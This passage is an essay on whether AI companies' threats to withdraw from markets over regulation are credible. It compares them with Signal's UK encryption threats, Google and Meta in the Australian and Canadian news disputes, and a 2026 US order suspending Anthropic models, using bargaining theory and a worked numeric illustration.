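The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any delay. This is weak evidence about the Act's eventual effect, because its duties for general-purpose models applied only during the last ten months of the data, from August 2025, and the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, after the data end. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported the researchers' warning that enforcement might create barriers later.

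The study also did not go through formal peer review, and it covers only four companies. Companies do not always explain delays, and a company that dislikes a law has a reason to blame it, so judgements based on public statements may overstate the role of regulation. Markeviciute (2026), in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, went further than the researchers did and opened by attributing the whole 11% to data protection rules.

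The study also does not measure what Europeans gained from the rules. The consumer group BEUC and the privacy group noyb told TechRepublic that developers should make products that respect users' safety and privacy. A delay may mean a company is doing so. In 2024 Brazil's data protection authority stopped Meta from training its AI on Brazilian users' data. Meta negotiated and made changes, the authority lifted the suspension, and Meta's assistant launched there in October, according to *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024). The Italian dispute over ChatGPT had ended similarly.

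Delays became rarer over the period. The researchers found no model publicly released in the first five months of 2026 that a company had delayed or withheld in the EU or the UK. They suggest this was because regulators had clarified the rules, and because the companies had become commercial businesses with better compliance departments and more reason to sell everywhere. In those months companies restricted a few models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber, to selected organisations, but these restrictions applied everywhere.

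### When a government ends access

A US government order, rather than European law or a company's choice, caused Europe's most abrupt loss of AI models so far. On the afternoon of 12 June 2026, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The order cited national security, and a US official confirmed to Bloomberg Government that it came from the Commerce Department (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

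Anthropic cut off access to Fable 5 for all its customers, including Americans, because it had no reliable way to check people's nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its older models stayed available. The company obeyed but objected publicly. It said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government appeared to be worried about a narrow way of getting round the model's safeguards, and that other companies' models could already do what this method allowed. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. The government had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

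European politicians reacted much as they might have if a company had left. Al Carns, a British MP, complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reported that politicians in France, Finland and Germany called for Europe to depend less on American models, and that many of them looked to Mistral. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, said that Europeans had always known they were dependent but had "never really felt" it. The episode suggests that losing a leading model, even for under three weeks, alarms governments, and that they may respond by seeking other suppliers, which would weaken any later threat to leave.

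Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU or remove them from the market, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company that refuses to provide information or blocks an evaluation risks a fine for that alone, a lawyer told The Next Web (*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). As in Britain, a company that stays but refuses to comply may still lose access to the market.

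The Commission may be slow to go that far. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Commission had also spent months asking Anthropic for access to its Mythos model before the company agreed in June.

No AI company is known to have threatened in 2026 to leave the EU or anywhere else over regulation. When the Commission's powers took effect, an OpenAI executive told The Next Web that the company had "collaborated closely" with the Commission on implementing the Act, and Google said it would follow the rules. Companies may have said something different in private. The public learned of OpenAI's discussions about leaving California only because people close to the company talked to a newspaper.

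## What makes a threat to leave believable, and do AI companies meet the test?

Neither Signal nor OpenAI has yet had to choose between complying and leaving. No government has ordered Signal to scan messages, and the EU's final AI Act left out the classification that worried Altman. Officials who hear such a threat therefore have to guess whether the company would leave. There seems to be no published comparison of Signal's threat with an AI company's, so any comparison is an inference from what the companies have said and done.

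In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) defined a threat as a statement that, if the other side ignores you, you will do something you would clearly prefer not to do. A landlord who says he will knock down a profitable block of flats unless the council cuts property tax is making a threat. If you would want to carry it out, Schelling preferred to call it a "warning", and the only problem is getting the other side to believe you.

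Companies usually present their exit threats as warnings. When Google said in 2021 that it might withdraw its search engine from Australia, its managing director there, Mel Silva, told senators that this was "not a threat. It's a reality", as Startup Daily reported. A company will leave only if complying would hurt it more than leaving would. A threat that meets this test is credible, even if leaving would hurt the company more than the country. Schelling stressed that a threat can work even when the party making it has more to lose.

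A company can also make backing down more damaging to itself. Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* describes one way to do this: the company stakes its reputation, or a principle, on carrying out the threat. The penalty for backing down has to be larger than what the company would gain by giving in. Myerson's *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (2009) credits Schelling's work on commitment with shaping much of later game theory.

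Signal has staked its reputation on the same promise to several countries. If it gave in to one, the others would stop believing it, and so would its users. *Signal's Whittaker Threatens UK Exit Amid Phone-Screening Plan* (Martlew, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Whittaker again threatened to pull Signal out of the UK, this time over the plan to screen children's phones for nude images. That threat is riskier for Signal's reputation because the phone makers would do the screening. If the plan becomes law and Signal stays, it will have to explain that the screening never touched its encryption.

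In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways members can respond when an organisation gets worse. They can leave (exit) or stay and protest (voice). A threat to leave is a protest backed by the possibility of exit. In *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, Gehlbach assumes that exit causes losses and that the organisation's leaders can prevent it by changing their policy. Members who help set the policy get a share of what both sides save when nobody leaves. If a government would lose nothing when a company left, there would be nothing to share, and the company's threat would add nothing to its protest.

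### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose a government gains G if a company complies with a rule and loses D if the company leaves. Dropping the rule is worth zero. If the government believes the company would leave with probability p, insisting on the rule is worth (1 − p)G − pD on average. This is negative when p exceeds G/(G + D), so the government should then drop the rule.

Let G be 4. If D is 6, the threshold is 4/10, or 0.4. If D is 1, the threshold is 4/5, or 0.8.

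Signal resembles the second case, since it is likely to leave but has fewer users. WhatsApp resembles the first, since it has much more to lose by leaving but the country would miss it badly. Suppose ministers put the chance of losing Signal at 0.7 and WhatsApp at 0.5. Insisting is then worth 0.5 against Signal and −1 against WhatsApp, so ministers should stand firm against Signal and yield to WhatsApp, even though Signal is more likely to leave.

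This result assumes that G is the same for both apps, which is doubtful. Scanning a small app's messages would catch fewer offenders, and if G fell in proportion to D, the threshold for Signal would also be 0.4. G might fall even further. Index on Censorship, a free-expression group that opposes the scanning power, cites a barrister's opinion that offenders would switch apps if Ofcom ordered only one to scan. Signal is therefore at a disadvantage only if ministers fear losing a big app out of proportion to its size. They may well fear this, since millions of voters would notice the loss on the same day.

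Yielding may also harm a government, because other companies learn that threats work. If that harm is 1 rather than 0, the threshold for WhatsApp rises from 0.4 to 0.5, and the government should not yield to Signal unless it is certain that Signal would leave. Politicians who call a threat blackmail may be trying to show that yielding would do them such harm.

A quick retraction lowers p. If ministers who had put it at 0.5 for a company with a D of 6 now put it at 0.1, insisting becomes worth 3 instead of −1. Schelling warned that a concession can expose an earlier commitment "as a fraud" and make the other side doubt the next one, so anyone who backs down needs an excuse. Altman had one because he had only said what OpenAI would do if it could not comply. But European officials had reason to doubt his threat even before he said he had no plans to leave. Tech Wire Asia's *OpenAI can’t leave,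 won’t leave Europe* reported that he was travelling around Europe partly to find a place for a new office.

WhatsApp avoided some of this difficulty by saying it would refuse to comply, which left ministers to decide whether to block it. Schelling described this tactic as leaving the other side the "last clear chance" to avoid the damage.

### Signal's position and the AI companies'

Signal is funded mainly by donations, and in 2023 it estimated that it would need about $50 million a year by 2025. It has no shareholders to object if it leaves a country. It would lose some British donors by leaving Britain, but scanning messages could drive away donors everywhere. A nonprofit controlled OpenAI when Altman made his remark, so being a nonprofit does not by itself make a company willing to leave. But OpenAI also depended on investors, who do better if it sells in more places.

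WhatsApp is a commercial service, but its threat was fairly believable because only about 2% of its users are British, as Cathcart pointed out. Index on Censorship puts the number of British users at 42 million, a figure taken from the marketing site Backlinko. Britain may account for a larger share of WhatsApp's revenue than of its users, but it would still lose its main messaging app if WhatsApp left. A company is best placed to threaten to leave a country when most people there use its service but they make up a small share of its users.

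AI companies are not in that position in the EU, which has about 450 million people, many of them in rich countries. A company that left would give up a large part of the world market, probably to rivals. Its threat to leave a small country might be more believable, but a small country's law is also less likely to be worth fighting.

A threat to leave is also more believable when the rule would undermine the product itself. Scanning messages would break Signal's central promise to its users. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models mostly add work, such as testing, documentation and incident reports, and leave the chatbot itself unchanged. Schelling thought that commitments are more convincing when they rest on a principle than when they concern an amount. Signal can appeal to the principle that it never lets anyone inspect messages. If an AI company objects to the cost of compliance,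 regulators can offer to reduce that cost.

Signal also has more reason than an AI company to fear that a concession in one country will spread. British users exchange messages with people abroad, so a scanner on British phones would check those conversations too. In their joint letter of April 2023, the messaging companies warned of "hostile governments who may seek to draft copycat laws", as IAPP's *Encrypted chat app executives pen letter opposing UK Online Safety Bill* noted. For an AI company, complying in one country could make it easier or harder to operate in others. Once it has tested a model for the EU, it can use the same results elsewhere, which lowers the cost per country. But a rule about training data could force it either to train a separate model or to change the one it sells to everybody.

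The largest difference between Signal and AI companies is that an AI company can withhold one model or feature and keep selling the rest, while Signal can hardly withdraw in part. Leaving altogether is therefore rarely an AI company's cheapest response to a rule it dislikes.

### Google in Australia and Meta in Canada

Two disputes over paying for news show how commercial companies respond when a government presses a demand. In January 2021 Australia was preparing a law, the News Media Bargaining Code, to make Google and Facebook negotiate payments with news publishers. If talks failed, an arbitrator would choose between the two sides' final offers. The New Daily (2021) reported that Mel Silva, Google Australia's managing director, told a Senate committee that withdrawing the search engine would be "the only rational choice" if the law passed in that form.

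Google's threat to leave Australia was hard to believe because it had so much business there. Google told Australians that it served more than 19 million of them and had earned only about AU$10 million in 2019 from ads on news-related searches. Its Australian business made a pre-tax profit of AU$134 million that year. Leaving would have meant giving up all its search advertising there to avoid paying for news, a small part of its results.

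Google replied that the small part affected would grow, because if it had to pay publishers for links, other kinds of website could demand payment too. It said this would break the business model of any search engine. It also said that it could not just remove news, because the law defined news so broadly that no algorithm could separate it from everything else. Google was therefore claiming two of Signal's advantages, that the rule undermined the product itself and that partial withdrawal was impossible. But it was also offering to pay publishers through a separate programme, so it was willing to negotiate over money.

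Then Microsoft offered Australia a substitute. According to LBC's *Microsoft backs Australian plan to make Google pay for news*, Google had about 95% of the search market, and the prime minister, Scott Morrison, said he had discussed with Microsoft's chief executive whether its search engine, Bing, could replace Google. In *Microsoft’s Endorsement of Australia’s Proposal on Technology and the News*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith (2021), wrote that Bing had less than 5% of the market, but that Microsoft would keep it in Australia and was prepared to accept the law's obligations as Bing grew. In the illustration's terms, Microsoft was trying to reduce D. Its offer also made it harder for Google to argue that no search engine could operate under the law.

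Smith claimed that within 24 hours Google was telling Morrison it did not really want to leave. Smith was promoting a competitor, which is a reason for some caution about his account, but Google did stay.

But Google's condition for leaving never arose, so it is too simple to call its threat a failed bluff. The code took effect in March 2021, but InnovationAus reported that last-minute changes had allowed the companies to escape "designation", the step that would have put them under compulsory arbitration. The government kept arbitration in reserve, and Google paid publishers. The Australian Treasury's *News Media and Digital Platforms Mandatory Bargaining Code* (2022) found that the government had designated no company in the first year. Google had made 23 agreements with news businesses and Meta, Facebook's owner, had made 13, and the Treasury thought these highly unlikely without the code.

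Facebook made a narrower threat in Australia, to block news but keep everything else running. According to The New Daily, Facebook said it made "virtually zero" profit from news. It carried out the threat in February 2021 and agreed to restore news about a week later, after the government promised to amend the code.

Meta did the same in Canada. Parliament passed a similar law, the Online News Act, in June 2023, and on 1 August Meta began removing news from Facebook and Instagram there. Google had also threatened to remove news links, but in November it agreed to pay publishers about C$100 million a year.

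Meta's threat to remove news in Canada was credible even though Meta is as commercial as Google, so a threat can be credible without nonprofit funding. Meta valued news very little and could remove it while keeping its Canadian users and advertisers. For the same reason, carrying out the threat gave Meta limited power over the government. Meta had already shown in Australia that it would carry out such a threat, and Canada's Parliament still passed the law.

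Officials should probably believe an AI company that threatens to withhold a new voice feature from Europe, because it is in something like Meta's position. A company that threatens to abandon Europe is closer to Google's position, because it has a great deal to lose.

### How far the analogy holds

AI companies are most like Signal when a law requires something that nobody knows how to do. Altman suggested that the draft AI Act might do this, and Signal says that nobody knows how to scan encrypted messages safely. A law could, for example, require a developer to guarantee that a model will never reproduce anyone's personal data. If no method can guarantee that, the developer has to break the law or stop selling the model there, even if it wants to stay.

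A rule aimed at one group of people can also change an AI product for everyone, as Americans found when Anthropic had to block foreigners from using Fable 5. A European rule on how companies train their models might have the same effect, which would give a company the same reason Signal had to resist a demand from a single market.

The evidence so far favors the case against the analogy. The leading AI companies have all stayed in the EU, and the AI Act has not yet forced any of them to choose between compromising its product and leaving Europe. Altman's claim about technical limits was never tested, and a company lobbying over a draft law has an obvious reason to say it cannot comply.

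We can roughly check a company's claim that it cannot comply by looking at what its competitors do. Microsoft was prepared to accept the rules that Google called unworkable. In the encryption dispute, by contrast, the heads of seven competing messaging services signed the same letter against scanning, and none offered to scan messages to win the others' British users. They shared an interest in opposing the bill, so their agreement does not prove that they were right. Still, an AI company's claim would be much less believable if a rival with a similar model were already complying.

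### Is it right to threaten?

A threat to leave can be believable and still be wrong. Signal's moral case is that it would leave to protect its users from a state demand. In a March 2023 blog post, Whittaker called harm to children "a monstrous topic" but warned against letting "well-meaning emotions lead us to authoritarian futures". Wilson argued more firmly in the newspaper City AM, in *A 'spy clause' to break encrypted texts while preserving privacy*, that the power would be unjustified even with clear evidence that it made a real difference to child abuse and terrorism.

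Others object to the consequences of scanning. Index on Censorship says the UK would have to filter 1.3 trillion messages each year, and calculated that if a scanner flagged 0.001% of them, someone would have to review 13 million messages. That rate is hypothetical, and some of the flagged messages would be real evidence of abuse.

Child-protection groups see this refusal as a company blocking a safety measure. If Signal or WhatsApp can refuse to scan messages, the children in abuse images do not get the protection that scanning might have given them, and they never agreed to Signal's promise of privacy. This is a serious objection because Signal's argument that it must keep its users' trust does not cover people harmed by what some of those users send.

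Signal can say that scanning would harm its users. AI companies usually claim instead that a rule is unworkable or would cost more than it achieves, and they may be right about a particular rule. But the AI Act's duties on safety testing and incident reporting largely protect people other than the company, and a company that threatened to leave over them would be protecting its own budget and plans. An AI company could argue that some rules would harm its users, such as one that made it hand over private conversations, but it could hardly argue this about a duty to test a model for dangerous behaviour.

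One can also object to threats to leave on democratic grounds, whatever the company's motive. Fortune (2021) reported that the Australian senator Andrew Bragg had accused Google of trying to "blackmail" the country. Smith wrote that companies' readiness to withdraw services created "a new vulnerability for the world's democracies". A company is entitled to stop selling a product, and telling legislators beforehand can help them write a better law. The objection is stronger when the company doesn't really intend to leave, or when people depend on it so heavily that their elected government cannot risk testing the threat.
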